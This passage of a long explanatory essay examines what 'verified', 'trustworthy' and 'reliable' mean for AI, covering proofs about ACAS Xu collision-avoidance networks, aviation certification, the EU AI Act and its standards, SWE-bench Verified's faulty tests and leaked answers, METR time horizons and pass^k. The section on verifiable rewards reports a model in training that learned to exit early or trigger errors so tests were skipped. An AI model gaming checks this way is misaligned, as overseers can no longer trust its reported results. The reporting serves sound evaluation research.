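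Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so the network had a finite number of possible inputs. They divided all the possible near-collisions into about 1.27 million groups and worked backwards from each, one second at a time. If they could trace a path back to when the aircraft were still outside the system's range of about 60,000 feet, the system had failed to prevent that near-collision. They usually found such a path in less than a minute. When they replayed these encounters with the original networks, without the rounding, the aircraft still came too close.

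In one encounter, the drone was too slow to get out of the way after the intruder came into range. In a more worrying one, a faster intruder was approaching from behind, and the drone was already moving out of its path when the network turned it back into danger.

Random simulation was much worse at finding such cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters and found about 17 near-collisions per batch on average when the aircraft were at the same altitude. When the aircraft were also climbing or descending relative to each other, they found a near-collision in only about 7 percent of batches. Engineers often judge collision avoidance systems by how much they reduce near-collisions overall. A system can do well on that measure and still cause a few collisions that would not have happened without it.

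### What aviation certification asks for

Aviation regulators already accept some mathematical proofs. DO-333, a supplement to the airborne software document DO-178C, allows developers to use formal analysis in place of some reviews and tests. They must justify the soundness of the method and describe and justify every assumption. A company that wanted credit for a proof about a neural network would therefore have to account for rounding errors, bugs in the verifier and the computer the network will run on. It would also need evidence about the whole aircraft system, including sensor failures and late responses by pilots.

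A more basic difficulty is that DO-178C calls for developers to trace their code back to written requirements, but machine learning infers functions from data, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. ACAS Xu is an unusually easy case because the original table gives the intended advice at many points, whereas no such table exists for a camera that has to recognise a runway in fog.

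The American standards body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to fill this gap. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) outlined what a standard would need before machine learning could be used in safety-critical aircraft systems. The draft standard, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, was open for comments from August 1 to mid-September 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). In slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication.

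It is unclear whether the committee met that target. An undated glossary from The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, describes the standard as still in development. It says the first version will cover only models that learned from examples with known answers and are "frozen", meaning they do not keep learning in service. The ACAS Xu prototype would seem to qualify, because its networks learned from the table and do not change in flight. EUROCAE has also planned a companion document, with a target date of June 2027, on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

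A US government research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, names collision avoidance as a promising use of machine learning but finds that there is still uncertainty about how to certify it. The report was published in June 2026, but the research ended in September 2024.

### The case for narrow theorems

Katz and colleagues had mentioned several of these limits themselves. They noted the rounding problem and left for future work a proof that following the networks' advice would prevent collisions. Their work was useful even without that proof, because they found a network that disagreed with its table. For 130 combinations of network and property, they also gave far better evidence than any number of tests could have, even allowing for a small risk of rounding errors.

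Researchers have also found ways to close some of the gaps by changing the network so that the proof applies to it. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting a network's numbers to coarse steps, so that rounding errors are too small to matter. Szász and colleagues think practical soundness is achievable if the computer always does its additions in the same known order. Bak and Tran's grid could become part of the drone's software, which would make the proof apply to the system that flies. The network would then behave like a large lookup table, much like the one it replaced, but would still use far less memory.

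A reader who is told only that a network is "verified" cannot tell which ways of running it the result covers. Jia and Rinard therefore ask the makers of sound verifiers to state this. The missing details have done no visible harm in the case of ACAS Xu, because the networks were a prototype that researchers used mainly as a benchmark, but such details would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to install a similar system.

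One of Bak and Tran's positive results shows how many conditions a careful claim has to state. They proved that the system prevents near-collisions if the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof applies to the version with rounded inputs and depends on the same generous assumptions about the intruder, the sensors and the drone's response. It also checks for near-collisions only once a second, so two aircraft meeting head-on at these speeds could pass through the danger zone between checks. At 964 feet per second, still faster than an airliner normally cruises, they found a near-collision with the original networks. Most drones fly far slower, and their operators can see that the proof does not cover them because Bak and Tran stated the speed range.

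## "Trustworthy AI" in European law and standards

The European Union's AI Act aims to promote AI that is "human-centric and trustworthy". It covers programs that rank job applicants as well as programs that help run machinery, and no single set of conditions would suit them all. Bak and Tran had a much narrower aim, and they could prove something useful about the collision avoidance networks because they limited the claim to a range of speeds.

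### The 2019 guidelines

The phrase came into EU law from a group of 52 experts whom the European Commission appointed in 2018. Their *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) called for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
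- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

The guidelines were voluntary. They dealt mainly with ethics and robustness, since existing laws already covered lawfulness.

One of the group's members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, attacked the phrase "trustworthy AI" in *Der Tagesspiegel* that April. He called it conceptual nonsense: "Machines are not trustworthy; only humans can be trustworthy (or not)." He argued that a dishonest company or government with good, robust AI would be able to do more harm. He also complained that members from industry had pressed the group to drop its "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow.

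As a point about language, this goes too far. People sensibly ask whether a rope or an autopilot deserves their trust, and Lee and See's definition of trust covers machines as well as people. The guidelines' glossary also partly accepted Metzinger's point. It acknowledged that people don't usually ascribe trust to machines, and extended the idea to everyone who builds and runs a system.

His point about dishonest users is harder to answer. A drone that labels every ambulance correctly would also help an army that wants to hit ambulances. Under the guidelines, that army's conduct would be unlawful and unethical, but a buyer who hears "trustworthy AI" will probably take the term to describe the drone rather than how it is used.

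### Trustworthiness and acceptable risk

The EU AI Act became law in 2024. Article 1 lists promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI among the Act's purposes, and Article 3 defines 68 terms, but not "trust" or "trustworthy". The Australian engineer Zena Assaad criticises this gap in *What does it mean for AI to be ‘trustworthy’?*, warning that policies risk "shooting without a target" if they promote trustworthy AI without defining trust.

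The omission has limited effect because the Act does not penalise selling untrustworthy AI as such. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and imposes detailed duties on "high-risk" systems. Providers, the Act's term for the makers of these systems, must manage risks, govern their data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and meet accuracy requirements. Most of the 2019 requirements reappear among these duties, though lawmakers left environmental well-being largely to voluntary codes.

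Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute made the best-known criticism of this approach in 2023, when the Act was still a draft. They argued that the Commission had equated trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The draft sorted AI systems by risk and allowed high-risk ones onto the market if the remaining risk was acceptable, and the Commission presented the result as AI that people could trust. But experts and companies decide which risks are acceptable, while citizens' trust also depends on other things, such as their opinion of the institution using the system. Citizens might therefore distrust a system that passed, or trust it more than they should. The three concluded that the EU was overselling what its law could do.

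The final text supports them on high-risk systems. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable" but does not specify by whom. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard to fill in the details. Their draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), gives the task of judging to the provider and requires it to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". An annex discusses how to set such criteria for interference with fundamental rights.

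For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider also checks its own compliance. A company can therefore write the criteria, apply them and sign the declaration, much as the Nimrod project team graded its own fire hazard "Tolerable". However, the company must take account of the state of the art, and national authorities can inspect its work.

The criticism applies less well to other parts of the Act. A provider cannot avoid the bans by arguing that the risk is acceptable. After the draft that Laux and his colleagues analysed, lawmakers also added a right to an explanation of some decisions and a duty on public bodies to assess effects on fundamental rights before they use certain systems.

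Lawmakers defend the broad term partly as a way to increase the use of AI. The Commission's 2020 white paper argued that lack of trust was holding back its use, and the Pentagon justified its work on responsible AI in the same way. The stronger argument is that a broad term suits the way the EU regulates products. Since the 1980s, its laws on toys, machinery and much else have stated general requirements, and standards bodies have supplied the technical details. An accuracy figure suitable for a cancer scanner would mean little for a program that ranks job applicants, where people may not agree on the right answer, and any figure could soon be out of date. These are good reasons to leave numbers out of the law, provided that somebody supplies them elsewhere.

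### Article 15 and the missing number

Suppose the maker of the camera drone sells its classifier to a highway agency, which relies on it to clear lanes for ambulances. The Act lists safety components in the management of road traffic as high-risk. The army's copy is exempt because the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

Article 15 requires the highway version to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how that accuracy was measured.

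A test team could not work out from Article 15 how many vehicles to test, because the article does not specify a required success rate. The earlier calculation, in which 59 correct labels in a row gave 95 percent confidence, assumed a required rate of 95 percent. At the same confidence, the team would need 29 correct labels in a row if the provider decided that 90 percent was appropriate, and 299 if it chose 99 percent. Both tests would be rigorous, but they would support very different claims about the system's accuracy.

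The same article requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. This doesn't define how much resilience is enough, since an engineer can always add another camera or backup. A court would presumably take cost and the state of the art into account, but a test team needs to know what is enough before a case reaches court.

The Act is more precise about advertising. It defines a system's intended purpose by the conditions of use that the provider gives in the instructions, the technical documents and "promotional or sales materials". If the drone company promises correct labels "day and night" in its brochure, then using the classifier at dusk is part of the intended purpose, and the company has to manage the risks of that use. Such a rule would have given the people who advertised VIPER as proved a reason to check their wording.

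### Different meanings of "robustness"

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by Henrik Nolte, Miriam Rateike and Michèle Finck, finds that the Act splits what machine learning researchers call robustness into two categories. The Act's "robustness" concerns unintended errors, faults and inconsistencies, while its "cybersecurity" covers deliberate attacks, including images altered to fool a classifier.

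| User of the word | What the system must withstand | A test of the highway classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Act, under "robustness" | Errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings | Disconnect a camera, or send garbled images |
| The AI Act, under "cybersecurity" | Attempts to exploit weaknesses in the system | Try to alter its training data or fool it with a sticker |
| Machine learning researchers | Unfamiliar inputs, or inputs that an attacker has altered | Use pictures from another country, or search for a tiny change that alters a label |
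| Engineers | A stated variety of operating conditions | Fly the drone in heat, gusts and rain |

A provider could easily submit the wrong evidence for robustness. Certified robustness, a proof that covers tiny changes to an image, mainly supports a claim about cybersecurity in the Act's sense. It would provide little evidence that the classifier still works when the lens is dirty. The Act's distinction between robustness and cybersecurity also affects the most powerful general-purpose models, because Article 55 requires their providers to ensure adequate cybersecurity for them but does not mention robustness.

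The Act's "robustness" also overlaps with what other standards call resilience. ISO/IEC 22989, an international vocabulary for AI published in 2022, defines robustness as maintaining performance and resilience as recovering quickly after an incident. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. If the highway classifier detects a broken camera, stops labelling and alerts a human controller, its fail-safe plan counts towards robustness under the Act, but the classifier has not been robust under the ISO/IEC definition because it stopped performing.

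### Late standards and later deadlines

Harmonised standards were supposed to settle such questions. If a provider follows a standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that the system meets the matching requirement of the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission asked in May 2023 for the standards to be ready by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced what they called an exceptional and temporary measure to speed up the work.

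In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were missing. For the uses on the Act's list, such as recruitment and road traffic, the rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, and will now apply from December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety laws, they will apply from August 2, 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time.

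By late October 2026 only one harmonised standard was ready. It covers the provider's quality management system, meaning how the company organises its work. Like a design assurance level in aviation, it does not show how often the product fails.

The standard that will cover Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements is part of a series called "AI trustworthiness framework". *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a StandICT.eu call for experts, lists five subjects for the series: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Risk management, data quality, bias and cybersecurity have separate standards, so "trustworthiness" is now also the name of one group of documents.

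Work on a joint part for accuracy and robustness began in May 2025, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from the German standards body DIN. The committee later split that part in two, and DIN dates the start of the new robustness project to August 4, 2026, two days after the original deadline for high-risk systems. The part on logging is further ahead. It went out for comment in May 2026, but CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists its planned publication date as May 30, 2027. If the robustness part takes as long, providers will not have a standard for it by December 2027.

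It is hard to tell how much of the delay comes from the Act's vocabulary. The committee has to turn "appropriate" into something that a laboratory can check for very different products. It finished the management standard first, perhaps because procedures are easier to standardise than performance. But the committee also has a large workload. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards authority, counted 35 documents under development in July. Dozens of national bodies would still have had to agree even if the Act had defined its terms better.

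The public also has a limited view of these choices. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on November 27, 2026, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are made. This is relevant to Laux and his colleagues' criticism because the people who write the standards help decide how providers judge what risk is acceptable for everybody else.

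### One landing aid and two aviation regulators

Aviation has its own safety laws, so most of the Act does not apply directly to aircraft. Instead, the EU must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted the Act's vocabulary early and calls its whole approach "AI trustworthiness". In November 2025 it proposed its first detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness.

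According to the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), EASA's earlier concept paper groups its objectives under trustworthiness analysis, AI assurance, human factors and safety risk mitigation. The trustworthiness analysis includes an ethics assessment that follows the 2019 guidelines. EASA thus treats assurance as one part of trustworthiness, whereas Tate treats the two as separate.

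The FAA chose a narrower title in 2024, *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. The roadmap advises treating AI as a tool and not describing it as a person, so that responsibility stays with the humans who design and operate it. Metzinger would probably agree with this advice. The roadmap also separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing.

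A company might ask both agencies to approve a cockpit aid that uses a camera and a neural network to point out the runway to a pilot on approach. Both would want to know in which weather and at which airports it works, what happens if it marks a taxiway instead, and how the company knows that the training images were good enough. They would also treat a network that kept learning in service as a harder case.

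EASA would also ask how much of the pilot's work the aid takes over, whether its explanations are good enough for the pilot to use it, and whether pilots might rely on it too much or lose the skill of finding a runway without it. It would ask about personal data and environmental impact too. The FAA would have reason to ask about overreliance and lost skills, because both can cause crashes, but it has much less reason to ask about personal data or environmental impact in a roadmap for safety assurance.

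The two approaches therefore differ less in practice than the titles suggest. The advantage of the FAA's wording is that a company can tell which evidence bears on whether the aircraft will crash. EASA's wording reminds the company of duties it may have anyway under European law, but a good answer about energy use could make the file look stronger than the evidence on taxiways justifies.

### The European Defence Agency's list

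The European Defence Agency, which helps EU governments cooperate on military research, took up "trustworthiness" even though the Act exempts military systems. A working group of volunteers from companies, universities and defence ministries wrote its 2025 white paper as "food for thought", and the paper does not bind governments. The group used the Act's definition of AI and turned to civilian standards for much of the rest. It noted that most of those standards cover only programs that learn from labelled examples, while armed forces may want other kinds.

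The white paper's most practical proposal is for the buyer to list the risks of using AI and link each one to measurable properties before the critical design review, when a design is largely settled. Testers would then use the same measurements to check whether the precautions had worked. This resembles Tate's list of claims and evidence, and would have suited the Patriot, whose developers tested it with operators too late.

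The list of properties in the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness Properties Annex* (2025) is less useful. It has at least 36 entries, including accuracy and robustness but also sustainability and "sovereignty", meaning that the technology supports the independence of EU countries. Sovereignty may be a good reason to buy a European drone, but it does not make the drone less likely to hit the wrong target. The annex suggests no way to measure sovereignty, autonomy or certification.

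The working group explains trust better in its example than in its general statements. The white paper describes trustworthy military AI as "designed to inspire confidence among commanders, soldiers, and policymakers", which is close to the idea of building in trust that Tate rejected. The European Defence Agency's *Human Factors Case Study Annex* (2025) instead applies calibrated trust to a fictional drone operator.

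The drone operator has to stop armoured vehicles before they reach her own side's position. Her drone can finish an attack by itself if jamming cuts the radio link, but it cannot tell friend from foe, and she cannot call it back once the link is lost. Dust and poor video make it harder to decide whether to use this autonomous mode. After a colleague attacking manually loses the signal on the final approach, the operator switches to autonomous mode, and her drone hits its target. The working group points out that she had little information to go on, and does not treat the hit as proof that she judged well. It recommends showing operators an estimate of the drone's chance of tracking and hitting a target in the current conditions. Such an estimate would help her far more than a general statement that the drone is trustworthy.

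### Attempts at a common vocabulary

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of trustworthiness that lawmakers could adopt. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models*, examined 68 papers on language models that mentioned trust in their abstracts, and found 18 different definitions of trust or trustworthiness. They warn that this variety makes "ethics washing" easier, meaning talk about ethics without accepting real obligations. Metzinger had used the same phrase about the 2019 guidelines. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, describe a more basic division between writers who treat trustworthiness as a property of the system and those who treat it as the user's perception of the system. A persuasive interface could improve the user's perception without changing the system's properties.

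The EU and the United States tried to agree on terms through a joint list, which had 65 entries in its first edition in 2023 and a second edition the following year. Its entry for "trustworthy AI" combines the EU's three components (lawful, ethical and robust) with a list of characteristics from NIST, the US standards agency. The entry includes no test for whether a particular system meets either set of criteria.

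ISO/IEC 22989 is more precise, and the European Defence Agency's use of it is a fair trial of what a shared vocabulary can do. The properties annex cites the standard for its definition of reliability, which begins with "consistent intended behaviour and results". To measure this, it recommends five checks from machine learning:

- performance on familiar data
- performance on slightly unfamiliar data
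- the ability to recognise data that is very different
- the calibration of the system's confidence
- resistance to inputs that an attacker has altered

Failure rates appear under "dependability", not under reliability, where engineers would expect them. A drone could therefore score perfectly for reliability if its classifier did well, even if its motors failed every ten minutes.

The annex also defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", wording that ISO and the IEC later softened. The white paper's own list gives this definition under the label "Local Robustness", though machine learning researchers use that term much more narrowly, for resistance to small changes around a single input.

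Legal drafters face the same difficulty with "safety". In a note to its draft on logging, CEN warns readers that product standards use the word for the absence of unacceptable risk, while this document uses it for protection from harm, where harm includes interference with fundamental rights. A recruitment program that illegally rejected older applicants would then be a safety problem, a usage that an aircraft engineer would not expect.

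*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a more recent agenda from computer security, also calls for harmonised terminology. It draws on consultations with more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society. The participants ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems among the ten most important priorities, but not harmonised terminology. That order seems right, because a usable audit protocol has to define its terms anyway. A shared definition is not enough by itself, since the European Defence Agency had one for reliability and still left out the motors.

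## "Verified" benchmarks and "reliable" AI agents

Many tests of language models are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, was released in August 2024, and model developers soon began routinely reporting scores on it when they announced new models. It tests agents, which are language models with tools that let them read files, edit code and run programs over many steps.

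### What the annotators checked

Researchers built the original SWE-bench in 2023 from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts with an issue, a user's report of a bug or missing feature that a human programmer has since fixed. The agent gets the issue's text and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch (a change to the code). A program then runs two groups of tests that the agent has not seen. The first group failed before the human's fix and passed after it, so these tests check the repair. The second group passed both before and after, so these tests check that the patch has not broken anything else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

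The human programmers had written these tests to check their own fixes, and some tests required details that nobody could have guessed. In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), a user complained that a library ignored a setting called "copy". The hidden test required a warning message with the exact wording that the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not read.

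OpenAI used SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for tracking dangerous capabilities, and a test that underestimated models could hide a risk. OpenAI therefore had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three people rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague its description was and on how likely its tests were to reject a valid patch. OpenAI dropped a task if anyone gave it a 2 or 3 on either question or reported another major problem. That removed 68.3 percent of the tasks, and OpenAI and the benchmark's creators took 500 from the rest. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2 percent on the new set, compared with 16 percent on the original.

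In SWE-bench Verified, "verified" described the tasks. According to SWE-bench's website, annotators made sure that descriptions were clear, tests correct and tasks solvable. Nobody had verified the models' patches, so a score of 70 percent did not mean that a model had produced verified software 70 percent of the time. The annotators rated whether tests would reject good patches, but they could report tests that would accept bad ones only in a comments box. In engineering terms, they verified each task against a rubric but did not try to validate the benchmark, which would have meant finding out whether a high score predicts useful work.

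### Faulty tests and leaked answers

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4 percent). In 49 of these, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, one task's tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

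The 59.4 percent applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with, where faulty tests should be unusually common. Still, the 82 flawed tasks are 16.4 percent of the whole benchmark, and OpenAI left 362 tasks unaudited. The research group Epoch AI had earlier been "confident" that only 5 to 10 percent of the tasks were flawed, largely because three annotators had checked each one. That inference was reasonable but probably wrong. In 2024 the annotators had to imagine valid patches that a test might reject, whereas by 2026 OpenAI had dozens of real attempts at each task.

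The other problem was leaked answers. The tasks and the human fixes are public, and companies train models on public code, as OpenAI had warned when it released the benchmark. For the audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this for one task from its identification number alone.

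A model that has already seen the answer to a task can pass even when the task's tests are faulty. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. Thirty-one tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points. The best published score had risen by slightly less in the previous six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. This doesn't prove that memory explains the gain, because older models may have remembered answers too. OpenAI competes on these scores, so its verdict calls for some caution, though its first evidence of leaks came from its own model.

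OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then had to retract the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of its 731 public tasks are broken. The best pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If only 70 percent of the tasks are sound, the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete fix can pass. Human reviewers named this as the most common fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark. Since some faults lower a score and others raise it, a reader can't correct for them by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

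The name "Verified" was at most a minor cause of these problems. It may have discouraged people from checking the tasks again, but the answers would have leaked whatever the benchmark was called.

### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

A software project's maintainers decide which patches go into it, so their opinion is closer to validation than a test result is. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, paid four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 patches by five models, without telling them whether a human or an AI had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that their projects had adopted. They accepted only 68 percent of these, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68.

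After this adjustment, acceptance rates still averaged about 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have gone into the project. Some only had poor style, which a programmer might correct in minutes. Others broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem.

METR does not treat this as a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt each, while human programmers usually revise their work in response to comments, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so current models may do better.

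The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. Differences in method may explain the apparent conflict with OpenAI's audit. OpenAI had picked out tasks that a strong model kept failing. It also asked whether a test could reject working code, while METR asked whether a maintainer would accept a particular patch, and maintainers turn down some code that works. The two results are compatible if the benchmark contains some tests that are too strict and many that are too lenient.

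### Verifiable rewards

AI companies use automatic tests to train models as well as to grade them. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The reward is "verifiable" if a program can compute it by checking the result, for instance by running tests on code or comparing a number with a known answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, credits this method with recent gains in programming and mathematics. The method is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research.

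A verifiable reward guarantees only that the checker can return a pass or fail result. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the larger of two numbers, and the checker tests it on 3 and 5, then on 2 and 9. A function that always returns the second number passes both tests. A third test, on 7 and 4, would catch it, but a function that stored the three expected answers would still pass. The checker could catch both functions by using new random numbers each time.

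A weak test does more damage in training than in measurement. Suppose a model's honest attempts pass 30 percent of the time, while a shortcut always passes but the model tries it only once in 1,000 attempts at first. On average, the shortcut earns more than three times the reward of an honest attempt, so training makes it more common, and it may eventually replace honest attempts.

In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model being trained on programming tasks learned to exit the program before all the tests had run, and to trigger an error that made the testing software skip them. Researchers call this reward hacking. It also affects evaluations, so METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for reward hacks in its own test runs, and has people review the suspicious ones before it publishes a result.

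Better checkers help, but most work has nothing nearly as strict as a formal proof checker, which rejects any proof with a missing step. Even with one, somebody has to make sure that the theorem is the one they wanted, as the VIPER team found.

### Time horizons

A benchmark score does not show how hard the tasks were. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, rates difficulty by how long tasks take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first times skilled people on most of the tasks, which are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate against the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. It does not measure how long the agent can work, since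 agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80 percent horizon was only 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50 percent horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because it had relatively few tasks left that the newest models could not do (METR, 2026).

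METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Its curve does imply one. The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50 percent horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two published horizons give β ≈ 0.81. Setting p to 0.99 then gives a task of about 30 seconds. An employer who learned only that GPT-5 had "a two-hour time horizon" would hardly expect that.

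The 30-second figure is a fragile extrapolation. METR (2026) calculated that other reasonable curves would cut recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raise their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, although their doubling rate barely changed. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

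The largest uncertainty is whether the horizons apply to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and most have clear, automatic scoring. A November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the resulting evaluations useful.

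Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had described agents' performance on the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded in 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex programming tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. A manager deciding which jobs to give agents would not see that difference in a single average.

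Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these internal results with an extrapolation of METR's measure, which gives the leading models an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1, 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which puts that figure at about 12 minutes. The comparison is partly unfair, because a company's real tasks may include some that nobody could complete. If one task in five were impossible at every length, even a perfect agent would only just reach 80 percent. Epoch AI's experience still supports Naam's comparison. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

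### Repeated trials

An agent with an 80 percent success rate could succeed every time on four-fifths of the tasks and always fail the rest, or it could have an 80 percent chance of success on every task. The difference matters to anyone who uses the agent for the same job every day. Repeated-trial scores, often written pass^k, measure the chance that an agent succeeds on a task k times in a row.

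If an agent has an independent 90 percent chance of success on every run, its chance of completing a task eight times in a row is 0.9^8, or about 43 percent. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth will complete 90 percent of the tasks eight times in a row. Both agents have an average score of 90 percent, but the second is easier to work with because its user can learn which tasks not to give it.

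Real agents fall between complete consistency and pure chance. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, it would have succeeded eight times in a row on only 0.4 percent of tasks. Shunyu Yao and colleagues, who introduced pass^k in 2024, tested agents on simulated customer service. GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks in a single try, and on fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks eight times in a row.

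A more familiar score, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success, pass@8 is 99.6 percent and pass^8 is 0.4 percent. A company could truthfully advertise either figure. Pass@8 is relevant to a mathematician who needs one correct proof and can recognise it, and pass^8 to an airline whose agent must apply the refund rules correctly to every customer.

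*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a paper from Princeton, borrows from safety-critical engineering to divide an agent's reliability into four parts:

- Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions.
- Robustness is whether its performance declines gradually or collapses when conditions change.
- Predictability is whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail.
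- Safety is how severe the consequences are when it does fail.

The researchers turned these into twelve measures and applied them to 14 models on two benchmarks. They found that large recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Most of the models handled simulated technical faults well but did worse when someone reworded the instructions without changing their meaning.

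These four parts are more useful to a buyer than one average, but they stretch the engineer's definition of reliability. An agent that fails the same way every time is perfectly consistent, and engineers usually distinguish safety from reliability. A buyer therefore needs the success rate and all four parts separately. The paper also does not give the probability of a disaster per hour or per task, which aviation regulators ask for.

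### What it would take to show one failure in a billion hours

It is misleading to compare an agent that fails one task in five with aviation's target of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours (10^-9 per hour). The aviation target covers only failures that could destroy the aircraft, while most failed benchmark tasks would do little harm. A fair comparison would need the rate at which agents cause disasters, which is much harder to measure than a success rate.

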